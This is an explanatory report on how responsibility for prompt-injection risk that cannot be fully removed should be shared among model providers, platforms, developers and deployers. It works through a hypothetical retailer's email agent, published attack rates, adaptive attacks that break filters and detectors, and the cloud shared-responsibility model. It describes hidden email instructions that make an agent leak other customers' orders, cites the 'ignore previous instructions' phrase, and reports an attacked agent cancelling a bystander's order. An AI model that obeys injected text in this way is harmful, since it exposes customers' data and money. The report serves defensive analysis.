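# Dividing responsibility for unfixable AI model vulnerabilities between providers and deployers

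## Vulnerabilities that cannot be fixed, and the parties around them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Companies build these models into products that answer customers and search documents, and increasingly into agents, which are models connected to tools that let them send, buy or delete things. Engineers can find and repair ordinary bugs in these products, but known methods can only make a few other weaknesses rarer or less harmful, not remove them. The best known is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Some attacks will succeed even after everyone involved has taken the precautions they are going to take. The remaining risk is called the residual risk, and someone bears it even if nobody has decided who should.

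A hypothetical online retailer has a support agent that reads 50,000 emails a month, can look up the orders of 2 million customers and can refund up to €200. A software firm built the agent on a model that it accesses through a cloud platform. An attacker sends an email that looks like a complaint about a late parcel. Further down, where a human reader would probably not notice, the email contains instructions for the agent, such as to look up other people's orders and put the details in its reply. The agent usually ignores such text, but this time it follows the instructions.

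### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

To handle the email, the software firm's code combines the firm's own instructions, the email, and perhaps the result of an order lookup into one text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. Labels can mark the source of each part, but the labels are tokens too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and separators as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Model companies also train their models to rank instructions by source, as OpenAI describes in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). This ranking is a learned habit, possibly a strong one, that no built-in mechanism enforces.

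Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Careless websites used to paste visitors' text straight into queries written in SQL, a database language, so a visitor could type a fragment of SQL and have the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the query's structure before adding the visitor's text, so the database cannot treat that text as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

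In December 2025 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers against relying on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may therefore never be mitigated in the way SQL injection was. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. The retailer's agent fits this description because the attacker cannot open the order database but the agent can. Programmers can normally repair a confused deputy, but David C argues that models are "inherently confusable", so the people who own the risk have to manage what remains,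 and if they cannot tolerate it, an LLM may be the wrong tool.

The warning reflects the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when a great many websites used SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and David C fears a repeat as companies put generative AI into most of their applications.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the "next token" point into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a word such as "you" gets the same numbers whether the software firm wrote it or the attacker did. Now suppose that someone inspects one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can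 reach is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the trusted and untrusted representations lie. It is 0 when the two are distributed identically, which makes the guess a coin toss, and 1 when they never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. Embeddings certainly overlap, because instructions and emails share a vocabulary. Deeper in the model, where each representation has absorbed its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. The assumption looks reasonable given how many attacks have worked, but this part of the argument is only as good as the assumption. They combine it with the observation that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on refusals and tool use, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover every way of rewriting an attack. They conclude that nothing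 inside this shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention. The theorem gives no figure for how often attacks succeed.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Attackers can inject instructions into a model directly or indirectly, and the difference matters later for deciding who should be responsible for the result. In a direct injection, the person using the system types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instructions in material that the system will process later, and doesn't need access to the system. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI likewise defines direct attacks as coming from the user and indirect ones as arriving in material supplied through a tool. David C's example of an indirect injection is a job applicant who hides a line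 in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. The retailer's hostile email is also indirect, since its author has no account on the system and the agent reads the email as material to work on.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break rules set by the company that trained it, such as the rule against helping with weapons. A direct injection targets the instructions of whoever built the application, so a single message can be both. People use the terms loosely. For example, Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* quotes Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo, who calls the familiar "ignore previous instructions" trick a jailbreak. He sees the real trouble in models connected to tools, money and private files, where hidden text can hijack an agent without a human ever seeing it.

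A rule that blames users for jailbreaks is sensible because the user is the wrongdoer and has usually accepted terms of use that forbid jailbreaking. The same rule would be a poor one for indirect injections through email, where the user may have done nothing except ask for a summary of the inbox.

### What "unfixable" does and does not mean

Pant and colleagues' theorem covers models that process instructions and data together and whose own output decides what happens next. They list the designs it does not cover. A system could run trusted and untrusted text through separate encoders, or its architecture could prevent untrusted tokens from influencing the tokens that matter for control. Today's mainstream models do neither. A third option, which needs no new model, is for a mechanism outside the model to decide whether an action goes ahead. The retailer's €200 ceiling is such a mechanism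 if ordinary code enforces it, but not if the firm has only written it into the model's instructions. With the ceiling enforced in code, no email can obtain a refund above €200, though one may still obtain a refund up to that amount.

"Unfixable" describes current models on their own. It does not imply that attacks usually work or that all defences are equally good, and a better architecture could make the label wrong. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that learned gates on a model's attention, the mechanism by which tokens influence one another, improve its resistance to injection. The lifecycle survey lists other candidates, including blocks of data that a model could read but not execute. The history of buffer overflows, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as if it were code, is somewhat encouraging. Pant and colleagues note that containing them took roughly three decades of layered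 defences, ending in programming languages that remove the bug altogether.

A clean separation might still not be enough for agents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, ask what an agent should do with an email requesting a travel refund and stating that the department head has approved it. The email contains no smuggled command. It contains a claim, which may be true. An agent that ignores all such claims will block genuine approvals, and an agent that believes them will pay liars. Their proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can check. In one the action is appropriate; in the other an attacker has produced the same appearance. The agent must act with the same probability in both, so making it more cautious towards the attacker makes it equally unhelpful to the honest sender. (The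 security property in the inseparability theorem lets behaviour depend on what untrusted text means, so it would not catch a plain lie either.)

How much this proves depends on what the agent can verify, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not shown such pairs of situations always exist. The retailer can catch a false claim of approval by checking its own records, but a customer's claim that the parcel arrived broken is much harder to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) holds that separating instructions from data, if anyone can achieve it, would stop many injections, but that hostile data could still corrupt what an agent does, for example through the values it passes to a tool. When an injection relies on claims the agent cannot easily check, it is close to ordinary fraud, and shops bore losses from fraud long before they had agents.

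### What the laboratories say

The companies that train the leading models do not promise to eliminate prompt injection. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" and advises limiting what an agent can do until research makes detection reliable. When Anthropic announced stronger defences for its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, it called the problem far from solved and said that no browser agent is immune, though it hopes agents will eventually be able to do high-value work without significant risk of injection. OpenAI was the most pessimistic about a complete solution. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". At Google, Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s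 continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and described continuous work to find new attacks and update defences.

Later results challenge this consensus somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker used to train the company's GPT-5.6 models, after which the attacker's direct injections almost never worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. That result depended on two layers of protective software around the model, one scanning incoming text and one blocking dangerous actions. Some attacks succeeded without these layers, and some also succeeded on a broader test by an outside firm. This is about what one would expect if system design can reduce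 the weakness but the model still has it. For a narrow enough task, the remaining risk could still become too small to dispute.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) comes closest to the retailer's situation. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it limits refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human would, but adds that such a model is not always feasible or cost-effective. Resisting better than a human is a more modest standard than immunity, and arguably the relevant one for a shop.

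These statements are also convenient for the companies that make them, since a supplier that has warned its customers is presumably better placed in a later dispute than one that promised a fix. But outsiders with less at stake agree. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026.

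### The parties in the chain

Between the training of a model and an email that goes wrong there are usually several organisations.

- The model provider trains the model and supplies it. Only this company can retrain it.
- The platform provider, often a cloud company, hosts models and tools for others to build on.
- The application developer builds a product on the model. In the example this is the software firm, which wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the order database. The EU's AI Act usually calls this party the "provider" of the AI system, which invites confusion with the model provider.
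- The deployer puts the application to use under its own authority. Here that is the retailer, though a deployer may also be its own developer.
- The end user operates the application or is served by it, like the customer who writes in about a parcel.

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both the model provider and the application developer for its Atlas browser, so it can retrain the model and change the product around it together. In the retailer's chain, four companies share the same work, and a change by one can undo the work of another. For example, Willison (2022) noted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that a developer who moves to a new version of a model has to start again on defences, because the new version may interpret prompts in subtly different ways.

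The attacker is the party most obviously at fault, but will often be anonymous or out of reach. The person harmed may not be one of the five. OpenAI tested its automated attacker on an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Among other things, the attack made the agent cancel the order of a customer who had no part in the exchange. In the retailer's case, the equivalent is someone who bought a lamp two years ago and has never written to the support address, but whose name and home address now appear in a reply to a stranger.

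### Four things that "responsibility" can mean

People who argue about who is responsible for a successful injection may mean any of four things, and in most disputes they don't distinguish among the four.

Reducing the risk means making attacks rarer or less harmful in advance, by training the model, filtering what it reads or limiting what it may do. Several parties can do this at once.

Disclosing the risk does not reduce it, but tells the next party in the chain how much remains so that they can decide whether to accept it. Anthropic says it publishes its attack results partly so that customers can make informed decisions about deployment.

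Once an attack has succeeded, somebody has to notice it, stop the agent, undo what can be undone and tell the people affected. David C's advice to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use helps with this response as well as with early detection, because without records nobody can work out what the email did.

Paying means bearing the cost of the harm. The law may impose liability (a duty to compensate), or a contract may move the cost from one company to another. Otherwise, the loss stays with whoever suffered it.

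The reaction to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams shows how easily the question of who should reduce a risk gets confused with the question of who should pay for the losses. The Decoder objected that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to resist scams whereas prompt injection needs a technical fix from OpenAI. This is partly fair as a point about reducing the risk. The Atlas post asks users to stay logged out of websites where they can, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid very broad instructions, but it also commits OpenAI to continual retraining and searching for attacks. The post doesn't cover who should pay for losses. Someone could agree that users should check confirmation requests and still think that OpenAI should bear the loss when hidden text defeats a careful user. Concluding that OpenAI owes nothing because it can't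 remove the weakness, or everything because it is best placed to reduce it, would require a further argument about who should bear a loss that nobody could entirely prevent.

In the retailer's case, too, the parties differ in what they can do, what they know and whether they are harmed. The model provider can lower the odds that an agent obeys a hostile email. The software firm knows, or could find out, how often its agent fails under test, but may not have told the retailer. The retailer's staff will receive the first complaint. The customer whose address went to a stranger has already been harmed, whichever company ends up compensating them.

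## Estimating the risk that remains

Dividing the residual risk in the retailer's chain requires first estimating its size. The estimate depends on how many hostile emails will arrive, what share of them will succeed, and how much damage each success will do. Nobody can know the number of emails in advance. Model companies publish figures relevant to the success rate. The damage depends mostly on what the software firm allows the agent to access, and it is probably the most important of the three factors for a support agent.

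### Published attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Companies report it in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives separate rates for different kinds of work, with and without extra safeguards. The safeguards are probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions and, for browsing, a classifier that also blocks dangerous actions. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, an automated system from the security firm Gray Swan.

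| Claude Fable 5.1 at work | Attempts per scenario | Successes without injection safeguards | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

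Each cell holds two rates because an attacker needs to succeed only once, even after 199 failures. Anthropic describes the Shade tests as deliberately permissive, since Shade trained on the scenarios it was scored on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each attempt.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that allows some comparison between companies. British and American government AI testers and several model developers helped build it, and it uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1% of cases after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Fable 5.1's failures were mostly in graphical interfaces. Its rate was 0.0% for tool use, the category closest to the retailer's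 email agent.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in October OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robust to direct injection attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones. If the scores are the share of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. In August, according to TechRepublic, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against its sister models Terra and Luna. The retailer's hostile email is an indirect attack, so the indirect figures are the relevant ones.

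These success rates go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) was published on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. A retailer that receives a success rate from a supplier should check that the rate applies to the model version its agent runs on.

### Why figures from different vendors do not compare

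OpenAI's 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.1% for Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different attacks, scenarios and safeguards. Changing the attacker alone can change a result enormously. The older Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 in coding. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5 had looked much more robust than Fable 5 against the older attacker, but looked slightly less robust against the newer one.

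A benchmark can change while keeping its name. The Decoder reported Opus 5 at 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test, and Anthropic's later card lists it at 4.8%. Between the two reports, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began testing with Anthropic's blocking classifiers on.

Differences in safeguards also make models harder to compare. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, while other companies' models ran on their public services, which may include them. This probably puts Claude at a disadvantage, if anything, but nobody outside those companies can tell by how much.

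A customer's requests also may not be answered by the model it chose. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the older coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests addressed to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published 9.26% therefore measures the product as a whole, which is what a deployer needs, but it provides very little information about Fable 5.1.

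### What happens when attackers adapt

The retailer's software firm may also offer the reassurance that it has bought or built a defence that blocked nearly every attack in tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences of this kind, using methods adapted to each. Attack success rates against most of them had been reported as near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

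Developers had usually tested these defences on a fixed list of known attacks, or with generic automated attacks that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used an automated loop that proposes an attack text, measures how well it worked, keeps the most promising versions and repeats. They ran this loop with several search and training methods, and also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

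Three of the defences relied on prompt wording. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted prompt injections, both held the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but they failed against more than 95% of adaptive attacks. RPO, which uses an optimised prompt to resist jailbreaks, failed against 98% of adaptive attacks.

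Training the model on examples of attacks did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones, and StruQ and Circuit Breakers failed in every case tested. Among detectors, which scan text before or after the model handles it, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each failed against more than 90% of attacks, while PIGuard did slightly better, failing against 71%. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages.

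The last two defences relied on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden test that an injection should disrupt, and MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to see whether it tries to take the same actions as before. The attackers bypassed Data Sentinel in every case. They bypassed MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% once they did.

These numbers do not predict how often a criminal would succeed against the retailer. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, for the detectors, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. They were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They also grant that detectors stop unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of the attackers a shop faces. The study does undermine any estimate based on a fixed list of attacks. In Nasr and colleagues'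 view, failing to break a defence does not prove it secure, though the failure is stronger evidence when the testers tried harder.

Who counts as a strong attacker may also be changing. The human participants together succeeded on every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red as a strong automated attacker that scales up the search for weaknesses, and reported that its latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used robustness tests. If automated attackers catch up with people, strong attacks will become cheaper, and an attack success rate that a company measured with last year's attacker will be too low.

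### What application design achieves

The defences above are meant to stop a model from obeying hostile text. Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey, and to design the application so that obeying does little harm.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system of this kind called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against security policies. A hostile email can supply a false value, but it cannot add a step to the program, and a policy can prevent a customer's address from going into a message to a stranger.

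This guarantee depends on someone writing correct policies, not on how well either model resists manipulation. It does not cover text that merely misleads, such as a false summary. CaMeL is also somewhat less useful than an undefended system, completing 77% of AgentDojo tasks compared with 84%.

CaMeL relies on the requester being trustworthy. At the retailer, the requester may be the attacker, so the software firm would have to set the steps itself before any email arrives. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser, Creţu and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to restrict agents along these lines. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with consequences. In the simplest pattern, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, the agent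 commits to its sequence of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. In a third, isolated models each read one document and return only a narrow kind of answer, such as yes or no.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten case studies but, unlike the CaMeL team, do not measure completion rates. Their case studies instead show which tasks an agent can no longer do. For the retailer, ordinary code could match each email to an account, fetch that account's orders and give only those orders to the model. The model would draft a reply and perhaps propose a refund, but it would have no tool for looking up other customers. Because sender addresses are easy to forge, the code would also send replies only to the address on file. Such an agent could not help a customer who writes from a new address or someone asking about a gift that a relative ordered, so staff would have to handle those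 emails.

### A worked estimate

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 100 of the 600,000 emails that the retailer's agent reads in a year are hostile, and that each has a probability $p$ of working. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1% and $k$ at 100, this is 63%. Reducing $p$ to 0.1% lowers it to 9.5%.

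Now suppose the agent can look up any order, and a single success exposes the whole customer database at a cost of €4 million, or €2 per customer. A second theft of the same database adds little to the loss, so the expected annual loss is the probability of at least one success in a year multiplied by €4 million. That is about €2.5 million with the weaker model and €0.38 million with the better one.

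If the agent can reach only the sender's own order, the calculation changes because each success costs at most one €200 refund and the losses add up. With the weaker model, 100 attempts at a 1% success rate produce one success on average, for an expected loss of about €200.

| Invented example, per year | Agent can reach every order | Agent can reach only the sender's order |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of attempts succeed | about €2.5 million | about €200 |
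| 0.1% of attempts succeed | about €0.38 million | about €20 |

The better model cuts the loss in the first column by a factor of almost seven. Narrowing the agent's access cuts it by a factor of more than ten thousand, even with the weaker model. Narrow access also makes the estimate much less sensitive to the success rate, the number the retailer knows least about. Even if all 100 emails worked, the loss with narrow access would be €20,000. With access to the whole database, a €4 million loss would be almost certain at a success rate of 12.8%, the rate the stronger coding attacker achieved against Fable 5.1 with safeguards.

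The €200 estimate is too low because it assumes the software firm's code has no bugs. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a bug lets the agent reach every order, the expected loss with the weaker model rises by about €2,500, more than ten times the amount from refunds. Once the agent's access is narrow, most of the remaining risk lies in ordinary software, which engineers know how to test and repair.

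The cost of a successful attack needs to be estimated as carefully as its probability. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection, but an average of other organisations' losses does not account for how many records a particular agent can reach, which could be 2 million or one. A list of what the agent can read, send, spend and delete is a better starting point.

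An expected loss also doesn't show how severe a single loss could be. With a 9.5% chance each year of losing €4 million, the retailer would lose nothing in most years, but one loss could put it out of business. A small company may reasonably pay more than the expected €0.38 million a year to remove that risk.

### Whether attempts are independent

The formula assumes that each hostile email has the same, independent chance of succeeding. Real attempts depart from this assumption in two ways, which push the estimate in opposite directions.

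Data from system cards mostly show fewer breaches than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported that in a graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed within about two dozen tries, yet the breach rate after 200 tries was 78.6%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the older Shade attacker succeeded in 0.3% of its attempts on coding tasks. At that rate, the formula predicts a breach in 45% of scenarios after 200 attempts, but the attacker breached 7 of 40, or about 18%.

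This happens because an average rate mixes situations where attacks often succeed with others where they almost never do. The chance of no breach, $(1-p)^k$, is a convex function of $p$, so its average over different values of $p$ is at least as large as its value at the average $p$. The formula therefore overstates the chance of a breach when $p$ is fixed within each situation but varies between them. Suppose the retailer's agent is equally likely to be a type that attackers breach in 2% of attempts or a type they never breach. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a breach over 100 attempts is 43%, not 63%. The software firm could narrow this uncertainty by attacking its own agent, since it needs the rate for that agent alone, not an average over other people's.

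The formula can also understate the risk, because it assumes that an attacker's hundredth email is no better than the first. An attacker who can open an account, order something cheap and read the agent's replies can improve with each attempt, as the automated attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study did. Repeated failures do leave traces, but among 50,000 emails a month the firm would have to look for them. If it does, it can block the sender or change the agent before the hundredth email arrives.

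Dependence between attempts matters even more to a model provider than to a single shop. If 1,000 retailers ran similar agents, each with the better model and a 9.5% chance of a breach, the provider might expect about 95 breaches spread over the year. But an email that works on one agent may work on many. Anthropic says of its own products that an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent it works on. Breaches would then tend to happen around the same time, though the average number may be the same.

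### Agents whose access cannot be narrowed so far

A support agent has a narrow job, so the software firm can remove its access to almost everything an attacker would want. A general browsing agent has to read whatever pages its task leads to, often while logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent has to read files that strangers may have written, run commands and change software. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer meaningful safety guarantees. The risk estimate for such agents depends much more on the measured attack success rate.

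A test in which every attack fails can still leave a meaningful risk of loss. The browsing test made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and with safeguards on, all 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 failed. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence, which here is 0.27%. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 24% chance of at least one success. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten attempts in one scenario are not independent, and because the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and were not adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success, and the claim would cover only the kinds of attackers it had tested.

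The results for coding look worse. Even with probes on, the stronger Shade attacker breached 36 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1. However, it had trained on those scenarios, and a real attacker would not have.

The companies that deploy these agents can still limit the damage from a successful attack, though not as tightly as the retailer can. They can ask the user to confirm risky actions, although people tend to approve such requests out of habit. They can also give an agent temporary credentials for one task, or run it on an isolated copy of the files. A company whose coding agent has the keys to its live servers should count the loss of those servers as the damage from a successful attack. If the agent works on an isolated copy and has no keys, the main danger is bad code, which still has to get past whoever reviews it.

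## Mapping who controls what: shared responsibility models

The retailer's software firm can limit what the support agent can access, but only the model provider can retrain the model, and it has never seen the order database. Because each company controls some of the means of reducing the risk, dividing the risk requires a map of who controls what. Cloud companies drew such maps long before AI agents were common. Their shared responsibility models are published tables that set out which security tasks fall to the supplier and which to the customer. Microsoft (2016) was already explaining the idea to users of its Azure cloud, and AI companies and industry bodies have since adapted it.

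### The cloud original

A company that rents computing from a cloud provider shares responsibility for security with the provider. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides this into security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. AWS secures the buildings, hardware and networks, and the software that runs its services. The customer secures what it puts in the cloud, such as its data, applications and settings.

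The division of responsibility depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents little more than a virtual computer, and has to update the operating system, secure its applications and configure the firewall. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and the tools the customer builds on. With software as a service, such as webmail, the provider runs the whole application, and the customer mainly manages its users, settings and data.

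The customer always keeps a few tasks, which Microsoft lists as data, endpoints (the devices people connect with), accounts and access management. Other tasks fall to both sides. AWS patches its infrastructure, for example, while the customer patches its own operating system and applications. Because they patch different systems, neither has to wait for the other.

Shared responsibility works in cloud computing largely because each side controls what it has to secure and can complete that work. A customer can install a patch and check that it is there. After an incident, investigators can usually trace the cause to either the provider or the customer. Customers cannot repair a flaw in AWS's infrastructure, and AWS is only following instructions when a customer makes a folder of private files public.

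### The Snowflake thefts and a line that moved

A clear division of responsibility can still prove awkward. In spring 2024 a criminal group logged in to many of the databases that Snowflake hosts for other companies, offered the stolen data for sale and tried to extort the owners. According to TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024), Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* lists the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster among the victims.

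The criminals used passwords that malware had collected, in some cases as early as 2020, mostly from machines Snowflake did not own. The affected accounts did not require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone, so a stolen password was enough to log in.

Under the usual division this was the customers' failure, since they manage their own accounts and access. Snowflake (2024) reported that investigators had found no evidence that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its platform caused the thefts. But at the time Snowflake did not by default require users of new accounts to enrol in multi-factor authentication. It did not announce a policy that let administrators require it of every user until July 2024, after the thefts. When so many customers skip the same safeguard, the default is probably partly to blame.

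Snowflake then took on more of the work. It made multi-factor authentication the default for human users in accounts created from October 2024, and in December it announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. It later pushed that date back, and *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* schedules the last phase, which covers all existing users, for August to October 2026. Snowflake had simplified the timetable and extended it by two months after customers complained that it was too complex. It calls the new approach a shift from shared responsibility to "shared destiny", in which it does more to help customers secure their accounts.

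Snowflake did all this without accepting that its platform had been at fault. It could protect every customer with one change, which no single customer could do. A model provider has similar reach, because improving a model helps every application built on it. However, Snowflake had a remedy in a second login factor, which makes a stolen password nearly useless on its own. A model provider has no equivalent setting that would stop prompt injection.

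### AWS and the comparison with SQL injection

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service for building applications on hosted models. In its documentation, *Prompt injection security* makes AWS responsible for securing Bedrock and customers responsible for preventing prompt injection in their applications. It justifies this by analogy with databases. AWS supplies secure database engines, and customers are responsible for preventing SQL injection in the code they write around them.

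If the retailer's agent ran on Bedrock, AWS's customer would be the software firm. AWS divides responsibility only between itself and its customer, so the retailer is left out. AWS mentions the model provider only as a source of documentation that the customer should check.

It is fair to hold programmers responsible for SQL injection if they don't use parameterised queries, because database makers have given them a simple and complete fix. No such fix exists for prompt injection, which is why the NCSC rejects the comparison between the two.

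AWS's own advice shows the difficulty. It recommends parameterised queries and tells customers not to build inputs by joining pieces of text together. That is sound for the order database behind the agent, but the model has no parameterised input, and the agent works by joining the firm's instructions to a customer's email. AWS also recommends removing or escaping special characters, which would leave a hostile email written in ordinary words unchanged. Its other suggestions include a filter called Guardrails and an optional step in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe. Both are detectors, and the adaptive attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study beat each detector they tried most of the time.

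The analogy could even support the opposite allocation. If the supplier must provide an engine that can keep commands and data apart, then model providers have not yet done their part. This does not show that they are at fault, since nobody has built a mainstream model that can keep the two apart, but it removes the reason for treating every successful injection as a customer's coding error.

The principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs, differs from the other items on AWS's list. The software firm knows whether its support agent needs to see every order and can limit the agent's access accordingly, but AWS has no way of knowing. AWS therefore has a good argument for making the customer responsible for limiting what a hijacked agent can do, but a weak one for making the customer responsible for preventing the hijacking. AWS's page uses the word "preventing"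 for both.

### Suppliers that divide the work by layer

Microsoft splits an AI application into three layers and generally makes whoever runs a layer responsible for securing it. The AI platform layer runs the model and should filter harmful inputs, including jailbreaks. The application layer should inspect the text that goes into the model and how the model interacts with plugins and data connections. The usage layer covers access controls, monitoring, acceptable-use rules and staff training. In the retailer's case, the cloud platform is roughly responsible for the first layer, the software firm for the second and the retailer for the third.

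This improves on a two-way split because the platform has to do some of the filtering. Microsoft's general page on cloud responsibility still makes customers accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks". Customers can mitigate prompt injection even though they can't prevent it, but Microsoft does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

Microsoft also advises companies to start with finished software products, which leave the least for the customer to secure. A retailer that bought a complete support service would deal with one supplier instead of a chain of them. But the retailer could narrow the agent's access only as far as the supplier's settings allowed.

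Microsoft has a separate shared responsibility model for agents. The company says its Agent 365 product provides identity, policy and monitoring tools but does not control what an agent does while it runs. A customer's IT department can disable an agent that lacks the required controls, but the agent's developer is responsible for blocking a particular refund or reply.

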